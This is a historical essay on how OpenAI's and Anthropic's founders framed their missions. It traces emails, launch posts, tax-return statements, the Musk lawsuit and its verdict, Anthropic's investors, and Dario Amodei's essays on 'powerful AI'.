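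Yudkowsky probably did not influence Altman in person. In December 2022, two months before Altman's post, Yudkowsky wrote that as far as he could remember they had never met. His influence could have reached OpenAI through his writings and those of people he had influenced, such as Bostrom. It could also have come through DeepMind, which Yudkowsky had helped get funded and which Musk wanted to counter once Google owned it.

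## How OpenAI's mission statement was written and revised

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails in which the founders planned the laboratory and drafted its announcement. The emails show how the founders wrote OpenAI's first statement of purpose and whom they wanted it to impress.

### From "general AI" to "digital intelligence"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

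Altman's premise was much the same as Vinge's in 1993, but Altman concluded that he should build such a machine himself.

On 24 June Altman proposed that the mission should be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. A future in which many people had AI seemed safest to him, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that required when it was not obvious, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Giving five people this power was in tension with empowering individuals, but Musk replied, "Agree on all".

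By 22 November Brockman had a draft of the announcement. He told Musk that the message most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI could enter the field as "a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company. Musk wanted the post to appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook.

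On 8 December Musk sent Altman new opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman totally understood this. Brockman had made nearly the same point to Musk two weeks earlier. Altman replied within about an hour with a shorter version, and OpenAI published the announcement three days later.

| | Altman's proposal, 24 June | Musk's draft, 8 December | Altman's draft, 8 December | Published post, 11 December |
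|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | "create the first general AI" | advance "digital intelligence" | advance "digital intelligence" | advance "digital intelligence" |
| Who should have AI | individuals | everyone, "as broadly as possible" | everyone, "as broadly as possible" | everyone, as broadly "as is possible safely" |
| Safety | "a first-class requirement" | not mentioned | not mentioned | "safely" |
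| Warning to recruits | none | "the pay is low" | "the pay is low" | "the work is difficult" |

In the disclosed emails, "digital intelligence" first appears in Musk's draft, though he may have taken it from Brockman's draft, which Brockman sent only as a link. Neither Musk nor Altman discussed replacing "general AI" in their exchange of 8 December, so the emails show the purpose of the announcement more clearly than the reason for this change. The new phrase did suit that purpose, because almost any AI researcher could claim to be advancing digital intelligence, whereas setting out to create the first general AI meant declaring a race against Google. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also noted that the launch coincided with the field's biggest technical conference.

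The founders needed a persuasive mission because they offered less money than their competitors. OpenAI offered its first researchers $175,000 a year, while Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's laboratory. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers". He later reported that the team felt great and was joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.

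Later in the post, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI might eventually match people on "virtually every intellectual task", and that it was hard to fathom how much such a machine could help or damage society. This describes AGI without using the name. In an interview about the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, and Altman replied, "I expect that it will". The founders were therefore open about expecting superhuman machines, but left that expectation out of the stated goal.

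Before the launch, while assembling their team, Altman and Brockman also talked to MIRI, the movement's oldest organisation. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), the author reported these conversations, looked forward to working with them, and was optimistic that OpenAI would produce new research on making AI safe. In 2021 the author struck out the optimistic sentence as misleading, explaining that the feeling at the time had really been "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism".

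### The missing "safely"

The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement has changed since 2015. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the full text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIRI quoted the same words that day, MIT Technology Review quoted them from OpenAI's website on 12 December, and Future Timeline (2015) included them in a report on 16 December. By June 2026, OpenAI's page, still dated 11 December 2015, had "as possible" in place of "as is possible safely".

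Two early quotations have the shorter ending, but they may not show that OpenAI made the change almost at once, because both were pieced together from fragments. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog post of 17 December 2015, changes "to advance" to "advancing". The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) is dated 11 December, when Conn and MIRI were copying the longer ending. It attaches the clause to a phrase from much later in the announcement. Either writer could have produced "as possible" by tidying up, since it is the usual way to end such a clause.

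The change therefore happened at some point between 12 December 2015 and June 2026. It could have been a deliberate retreat or a copy-editor's correction of a clumsy phrase. OpenAI made at least one routine edit to the page, replacing its original Twitter account name with the current one.

The word "safely" limited how broadly AI should be spread. Both drafts of 8 December called for spreading AI "as broadly as possible" without any limit, so somebody added the word in the three days before publication. It was also the only form of "safe" in the announcement. Of the seven search terms, the original contains two, "benefit" and "safe", and the current version contains only "benefit".

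Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with LessWrong's readers, thought that distributing AI widely could be disastrous. He imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests a system for as long as safety requires, and a careless one, who wants only to finish first. The careless developer has the advantage because testing takes time. If the careful developer also publishes every discovery, the careless one can download the work and switch the machine on. Alexander accepted that openness would stop any single owner from becoming too powerful, but only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

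An acquaintance sent Musk a link to the post, and on 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense to be less open. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

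Less than a month after the launch, two founders agreed in private that openness was partly a way to attract staff. A blog from the rationalist community had prompted the exchange. The blog did not persuade them to give up the project, but it led Sutskever to say which part of the public promise he considered permanent.

OpenAI's later statements follow his distinction. The launch post was about distributing AI itself, whereas the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return for 2016 refers to distributing "AI's benefits". OpenAI can share those benefits, which might be money, medicines or access to a service it controls, without giving anyone a dangerous program. In the 2016 statement, the word "safe" appears in a separate promise to help the world build "safe AI technology". The shift from spreading AI to spreading its benefits is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than the later deletion of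 one word from an old announcement.

### AGI and the 2018 Charter

"AGI" soon appeared on OpenAI's website. On an undated "about" page from when it was still a nonprofit with 60 staff, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to distribute AGI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It expected AGI to be the most significant technology people would ever create, and wrote that being at the forefront of research would let it influence the conditions under which AGI was created. Of the search terms, the page contains only "AGI", "benefit" and "safe". It names Thiel among the sponsors.

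The founders also used the term "AGI" among themselves. In 2017, during an argument over who should control the for-profit company they were considering, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued against a structure that would let Musk do the same.

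OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It states the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the launch post's human-level machine, an AGI under this definition can't be a tool that needs a person to direct each step. It also has to do better than people, not just match them, but only at most economically valuable work instead of virtually every intellectual task. A machine could therefore be an AGI under the Charter and still be worse than people at raising children or writing poetry.

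If a system did all office work better than people but could not repair a roof, whether it met the Charter's definition would depend on whether "most" refers to wages, hours or kinds of job, and whether physical work counts. But economists could at least try to measure this, which nobody could do with Vinge's singularity. The definition also does not require the machine to improve itself, so someone who thought the singularity was nonsense could read the Charter as a plan for very profitable automation.

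In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In June 2015 Altman had wanted to create the first general AI. Under the Charter, OpenAI would still try to build AGI but would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This addresses the problem raised on Slate Star Codex, that competition could make a careful developer rush, but only if careful developers can recognise each other. OpenAI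 would decide whether a rival shared its values. Its founders had started the laboratory because they did not trust Google with AGI, so a lead by Google's DeepMind would not obviously have triggered the promise.

The Charter contains the same three search terms as the "about" page: "AGI", "benefit" and "safe". In it, OpenAI also said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research, as Sutskever had predicted in 2016.

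### Superintelligence in the company's posts

In 2023 OpenAI began to write about superintelligence under its own name. In February, three months after releasing ChatGPT, it published "Planning for AGI and beyond", in which Altman repeated the mission but defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". That definition is closer to the movement's idea of superhuman AI than the Charter's test of economic value is. The post describes the first AGI as a point on a continuum, with superintelligence further along.

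Altman, Brockman and Sutskever followed it in May with "Governance of superintelligence". They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and said AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, for any project above a certain level of capability. In July OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI warned in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and explained in a footnote that it had chosen the word over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability.

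All three posts also use "AGI" and discuss safety. In 2023, when OpenAI was already one of the best-known technology companies in the world, it used "superintelligence" in asking governments and researchers to prepare for something beyond its stated goal, so it did not permanently avoid the movement's vocabulary to look respectable. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its co-leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI did not add superintelligence to its mission statement.

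OpenAI has also adopted the movement's account of how superintelligence might arise. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, the company says it studies how to develop AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement", the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

### Why a charity's wording matters

Companies can usually change their slogans freely, as DeepMind did, but a charity has less freedom to change its mission because the law holds it to a purpose. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research whose results would benefit the public, and to making technology open source "when applicable". A donor who gives money for a particular charitable purpose may also create a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose, and the wording of the mission can then become evidence in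 court.

American charities also have to describe their mission in a yearly tax return. The tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison, a software developer, extracted and compared OpenAI's descriptions for every year from 2016 to 2024.

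| Tax year | What OpenAI's mission statement contained or changed | Search terms present |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly | "benefit", "safe" |
| 2018 | Removed the promises to work as part of a larger community and share plans openly | "benefit", "safe" |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" | "benefit", "safe" |
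| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI would now develop safe AI itself | "benefit", "safe" |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "benefit", "safe" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole statement with one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity | "AGI", "benefit" |

The years given are those the tax returns cover; OpenAI filed the returns later. OpenAI had used "AGI" on its website since its early years and had defined the term in 2018, but it used the term in this part of the return only for 2024. The 2021 phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence" means nearly the same thing but would not appear in a search for "AGI".

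The 2024 revision attracted the most attention because it removed safety from the statement. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to OpenAI becoming a more profit-focused business. Willison's comparison shows that the statement included "safe AI" from the start, but that OpenAI did not add the word "safely" until its 2022 return. Fortune (2026) reported instead that "safely" had been in every return before the one for 2024.

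The shorter mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* has the same wording as the Charter's mission without its definition of AGI, so the wording had already been public for seven years. Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI still described its work as building AI "that safely benefits humanity" and mentioned safety research and "frontier models". The shorter mission is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety.

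OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had appeared in every statement from 2016 to 2023. This deletion probably mattered more, because a company with shareholders could still promise to be safe but could hardly claim to be free of the need to make money for them.

### The restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. Altman signed the tax return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, so OpenAI submitted the shorter mission after the restructuring.

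In the return, OpenAI states that each of its related organisations is "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission". How much this protects the mission depends on who can enforce the obligation. According to Local News Matters, the boards of the nonprofit and the business were identical except for one person in May 2026, which made it unlikely that one would overrule the other. The shorter mission statement also gives the directors more discretion. A critic could have used the old statement to object to a decision driven by the need for revenue, but the new one is harder to use this way because almost any profitable product can be said to benefit humanity.

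### What the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its purpose and enriched themselves by turning it into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was attacking a competitor of his own AI company. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive more than $100 billion and Altman and Brockman to be removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

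The jury heard evidence on both sides about OpenAI's mission. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes on how he might make a billion dollars. David Schizer, one of Musk's experts, said people who work for nonprofits usually accept lower pay because they care about the mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, however, saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, and that one argument in its favour was the value it had created for the nonprofit.

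Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, as a witness. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not let him tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction, the danger that had brought the founders together. She ruled that the word "extinction" would be prejudicial.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claim, and OpenAI had argued that he could not rely on any harm from before August 2021. The first question on the verdict form was whether the deadline had passed. Because the jurors answered yes, they were instructed to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed as a result. In the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, Schrager reported that the jury was only advisory but that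 the judge said she would accept its verdict. The judge formally adopted it two days later.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether the founders' emails, the launch post or the tax statements had created a promise that Musk could enforce. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was pleased with it but agreed that it had not resolved whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

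Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review, reports that Musk's lawyers then asked for a separate final judgment on the claims the jury had rejected, so that they could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. By mid-August the judge had not granted one, and they had not filed an appeal. The judge had appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute. The remaining claims were mainly about competition between AI companies, so even a ruling on them might not address the mission.

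### The mission in 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but did not publish a prospectus that year. A prospectus would have had to explain the company's purpose to potential shareholders. Altman later said that going public that year would be "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). The one-sentence mission from the tax return therefore remained OpenAI's most recent formal statement. Of the search terms, it contains only "AGI" and "benefit".

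In a June post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the mission less formally as building AGI for everyone. *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, a report by 赵 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, covered the post. Altman and Pachocki promised every person on Earth a personal AGI, which recalls the "individual empowerment" in Altman's email of June 2015. They also wanted to speed up scientific progress and economic growth, and to build an automated AI researcher that people could still steer. They expected AI systems, working with human researchers, to do a large share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They wrote that automating everything would be empty and dangerous, and called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work fell behind.

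## Anthropic's founders, their backers and their choice of words

Dario Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts on superhuman machines, went to the dinner in Menlo Park and later worked at OpenAI as a researcher. He started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several others who had left OpenAI, nine years after the last Singularity Summit. Chris Olah, who appeared at that Summit as a Thiel Fellow, is the only Anthropic founder whose participation in a Summit is documented. The company's other connections with the singularity movement run mainly through effective altruism, a philosophy and community devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists prioritize risks from AI.

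Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish left OpenAI with the Amodeis, but leaving together is not evidence that any of them had a tie to the singularity movement or to effective altruism.

### Holden Karnofsky and the Amodeis

The Amodeis' closest link to effective altruism is Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky. He co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving.

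Karnofsky interviewed people at the Singularity Institute as an outsider. Coefficient Giving's *Jasen Murray and Others, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2015) introduces his notes. The institute gave up that name in 2013, so the interview probably took place before 2015.

Dario Amodei was advising Karnofsky's colleagues by the summer of 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a preliminary study of whether donors should fund work on the subject, lists him as a scientific adviser. The study recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one kind of risk, without endorsing everything in it. It also discussed his worry that people might lose control of a machine with badly chosen goals.

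Amodei also warned that if one country expected another to gain a great advantage from AI in war or espionage, the expectation alone could upset relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. He suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. GiveWell's staff thought that MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had paid less attention to such scenarios than to loss of control.

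Amodei and another adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, also recommended technical research into algorithms that could learn values and goals, so that programmers would not have to write them by hand, and into machine-learning systems that could better judge how likely they were to be right. GiveWell described MIRI's own research as more mathematical and philosophical than most work in machine learning. Amodei was working on a problem the movement had made prominent, but with the methods of his own field and his own view of which dangers people had neglected.

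Two years later the ties were closer. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board under the arrangement. Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Both Amodeis were therefore in close contact with someone who had spent years assessing the movement's arguments, though this doesn't establish what either of them believed about AI.

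### "Transformative AI"

Karnofsky also helped give a new vocabulary to people who took those arguments seriously. The GiveWell study mostly used the term "advanced artificial intelligence". For machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, it used "high-level machine intelligence", a term from a survey of researchers.

Neither term covered an important possibility in the study, that a narrower system might change the world first. GiveWell's example was a program that only analysed scientific papers and proposed experiments. It could speed up science a great deal even if it knew nothing about politics or strategy. Karnofsky had argued that developers might also build advanced AI tools before they built agents. An agent, in this sense, works out the likely consequences of various actions, scores them and takes the best, while a tool might only give a person an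 answer.

In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) proposed the term "transformative AI" for any AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The terms AGI and superintelligence describe a machine's abilities, whereas this term describes its effect on society. He meant it to be "more inclusive", so that a system could count even if it lacked many human abilities. A program that reads papers, for example, could be transformative without being an AGI. Conversely, a machine that equalled a person at every task but cost too much for anyone to run would be an AGI but would have little effect on society.

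The definition also let Karnofsky argue that AI was important without relying on an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that two such revolutions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Two events are too few to show how likely a third is, or that AI will cause it. But the weaker claim that such changes do happen is still of considerable help to a grant-maker deciding whether to fund work on the subject.

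Luke Muehlhauser's career followed the same path as the vocabulary. He had been executive director of MIRI and was working for GiveWell by August 2015. In 2019 he wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* for Open Philanthropy, explaining the term that replaced "singularity", which had put some researchers off by sounding outlandish. He wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew Open Philanthropy's work, and he thought the mistake understandable. The new term could mislead people by sounding familiar. Someone who hears a comparison with the industrial revolution may picture a large new industry, when the author means a change on the scale of the move from farming to factories.

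### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried

Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. His investment is the company's clearest financial tie to the singularity movement, because he had spoken at the last two Summits and held shares in DeepMind until Google bought it. Another investor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Altman had once suggested him as one of five people to oversee OpenAI's technology. The investors did not all come from one circle, since the announcement also lists Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, along with James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

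Anthropic's list of investors does not name Peter Thiel, who had backed both DeepMind and OpenAI, though it mentions "others". Thiel had wanted the singularity sooner, whereas Tallinn was worried about what powerful AI would do when it came. Amodei could offer safety research as the main attraction to an investor like Tallinn. He expected to concentrate on research in the near term, so he was not promising quick returns.

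The second round raised $580 million in 2022, largely from people associated with effective altruism. According to Anthropic, the lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's most famous donors. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

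Neither announcement gives the size of each investment or shows that the investors chose the company's words. The list of names is good evidence of who had confidence in Anthropic in its first two years, but weaker evidence of what the founders believed.

### The effective altruist label

Anthropic's launch announcement does not contain the words "effective altruism". The founders may not have wanted the label, or they may just have seen no reason to discuss a philosophy of giving while raising money to build AI systems. FTX's collapse gave companies a strong reason to avoid the label, but that came later, in late 2022.

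Anthropic also did not announce that it had hired Karnofsky, Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesperson confirmed the appointment after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He joined in January 2025 as a member of the technical staff and was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching safety measures to the abilities of its models. Fortune described him as closely associated with effective altruism and noted that the movement had become both influential and controversial.

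Anthropic was hiring its president's husband, which was the more ordinary reason for discretion. Fortune presented the appointment as another family connection at a company led by siblings. The discretion would also be consistent with wanting to keep a distance from effective altruism.

Some effective altruists had already questioned the marriage because they feared that Karnofsky's family interest in Anthropic could bias his views on how governments should regulate AI companies, probably without his noticing. He replied that he intended to be highly transparent about the conflict, and that his wife had pledged to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding. Pledging to give away most of a fortune is characteristic of effective altruists, which suggests that Daniela Amodei shared at least some of their values, whether or not she would have accepted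 the label.

### "Advanced AI" and the missing "safe"

In the 2021 announcement, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them "in a way that benefits people". "General" comes close to AGI, but systems can become steadily more general without reaching a threshold. The other adjectives came from engineering. Anthropic wanted large systems that people could steer and interpret, and that would behave dependably. Its past work, according to the announcement, included research on learning from human preferences, much the kind of project that Amodei had recommended to GiveWell in 2015.

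The announcement does not mention machines more intelligent than people or the danger of extinction. Of the seven search terms, it contains only "benefit" and "safe", the same two as OpenAI's 2015 launch post. OpenAI's founders also wrote in that post that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, a possibility Anthropic's announcement does not mention.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its certificate of incorporation also states its legal purpose. The prospectus for its share offering gives this purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic (2026) used the same words on its website under the heading "Our mission".

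| Text | Search terms present | Complete text? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, May 2021 | "benefit", "safe" | yes |
| Legal purpose, as quoted in 2026 | "benefit" | yes |
| Prospectus, cover and published quotations, October–November 2026 | "benefit", "safe" | no |

Anthropic introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company", but its legal purpose does not contain the word "safe". When OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence that lacked the word, critics took this as a sign that its priorities had changed. A reader who applied the same test to Anthropic would have to be just as suspicious, or accept "responsible" as a substitute. The comparison is a good reason not to infer much from one missing word in either case.

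GiveWell used the phrase "advanced AI" in 2015, and "long-term benefit" will sound familiar to effective altruists who emphasise the interests of future generations. Both phrases are too common to prove where Anthropic found them.

### Why Amodei dislikes the term "AGI"

In October 2024, more than three years after the company's launch, Amodei explained his choice of words in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do if everything went well. He wrote that he had not said much about the benefits before because market forces seemed likely to deliver them anyway, while people could still do a lot to change the risks. He also did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own product.

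Amodei's other reasons concerned how people in his field talked. He was put off by public figures, including leaders of AI companies, who described the world after AGI as if they would bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. He also objected that the small community that discussed radical futures often did so in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds, space exploration and a general cyberpunk feel. He thought this tone made people take the community's claims less seriously, brought in unstated assumptions about what sort of future was desirable, and often made the result read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture".

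He added that he was not questioning whether the technologies were possible, treating the tone of the predictions as a separate matter from their truth.

Amodei thought the term "AGI" had picked up some of the same associations. In a footnote he called it imprecise and complained of its "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". Goertzel and Legg had settled on "artificial general intelligence" about twenty years earlier instead of "Real AI", which seemed likely to offend other researchers.

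The powerful AI that Amodei described would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It could use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, and it could spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. Its owners could run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

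Amodei's machine would surely pass the economic test in OpenAI's Charter for any work done at a screen, and it would beat the best people in most intellectual fields. That is closer to superintelligence than to the human-level machine that many people mean by AGI. The new name made the discussion calmer, but the forecast was just as ambitious.

### A slower explosion

Amodei disagreed with many singularitarians about speed. He rejected "the Singularity", by which he meant the idea that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He also rejected the view that better-than-human intelligence would add little because data or social obstacles would limit the pace of progress.

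Amodei's argument borrows from economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once it has run out of planes. He proposed thinking about intelligence in the same way and asking what else limits a given task. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and some data does not exist yet. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws and people's habits slow progress further, and physics sets limits that nobody can overcome.

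This answers Vinge's argument from the speed of thought, because a biologist, however clever, still has to grow the cells.

He then estimated how much difference intelligence would make in biology. He thought that perhaps one discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, opens up a new area of work, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner; biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool. He concluded that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that powerful AI would therefore fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

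Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These positions look inconsistent, because the average speed is about the same in both cases. They fit together if part of the waiting cannot be shortened. Let *P* be the amount of progress, measured in years of ordinary human research, *s* the factor by which AI speeds up whatever can be sped up, and *L* the unavoidable delay. The time needed is then

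$$T = L + \frac{P}{s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the delay is 4 years and AI otherwise speeds up progress by a factor of 200. A century of progress would take 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 years, and a millennium would take 4 + 5 = 9 years. Even with infinitely fast AI, the century would still take 4 years. In practice, some delays would shrink as AI found new experimental methods, and Amodei expected AI to find ways around many obstacles over time.

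Amodei also thought powerful AI would probably help create more powerful AI but that, for the same reasons, the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. He therefore accepted a form of Good's self-improving machine but disputed how suddenly it would change everything else. The "Singularity" he described, which takes seconds or days, is an extreme version of the idea. Kurzweil's forecast rested on decades of exponential growth, so someone who accepted it could also agree with much of Amodei's argument.

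### Longer lives, in the language of medicine

Amodei's hopes for biology in the essay would have pleased the Extropians. His list began with infectious disease, cancer and Alzheimer's and ended with a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. After that, he thought, medicine might advance fast enough for most people then alive to live as long as they wanted. He expected people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he called "biological freedom". He also thought it was probably possible to improve cognitive functions across the board.

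These are transhumanist aims, whether or not Amodei would have accepted the name. He presented longer life as a continuation of medical history, noting that life expectancy had risen from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century and that another doubling would be "on trend". This is the weakest step in his biological argument, because the earlier rise came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which does not slow ageing. Amodei acknowledged the difference in a footnote but still relied on the trend, arguing that smooth trends usually combine many dissimilar causes.

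He thought uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but said he had left it out on purpose, because the technical and social difficulties probably put it beyond the ten years he was discussing. The omission also suited the essay's style, since uploaded minds were his first example of the "sci-fi" tone he wanted to avoid.

Amodei was not a complete outsider to the subculture he criticised. Near the end of his essay he drew a lesson from a novel by Iain M. Banks, admitting in a footnote that he was breaking his own rule about science fiction. He compared the lesson with a "well-known post" by Scott Alexander, the blogger whose attack on OpenAI's openness had reached Musk in 2016. He also thanked several people for reviewing drafts, including Jim McClave, apparently the same man who had invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. The reference to Alexander shows that Amodei read at least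 some of what the rationalist community read, but not that he learned about superhuman AI there.

He predicted that some people would find his vision tame. He thought that was good for society, which could absorb only so much change at once.

Amodei kept his preferred term in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 companion essay on AI's dangers whose subtitle refers to confronting "the Risks of Powerful AI". He also kept the image of a country of geniuses, as a short online review, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, shows. The reviewer thought that three of the five abilities Amodei listed remained significant obstacles, including greater intelligence than the best humans in most fields. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger long active in the rationalist community, was a friendlier critic. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier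 statements and thought it was written for people who knew the basics but had not considered the subject much. Such readers would be the most likely to be put off by the tone Amodei had complained about in 2024.

### The prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states the public benefit purpose on its cover, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats it word for word. The purpose does not include the word "safety", but the cover also refers to a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

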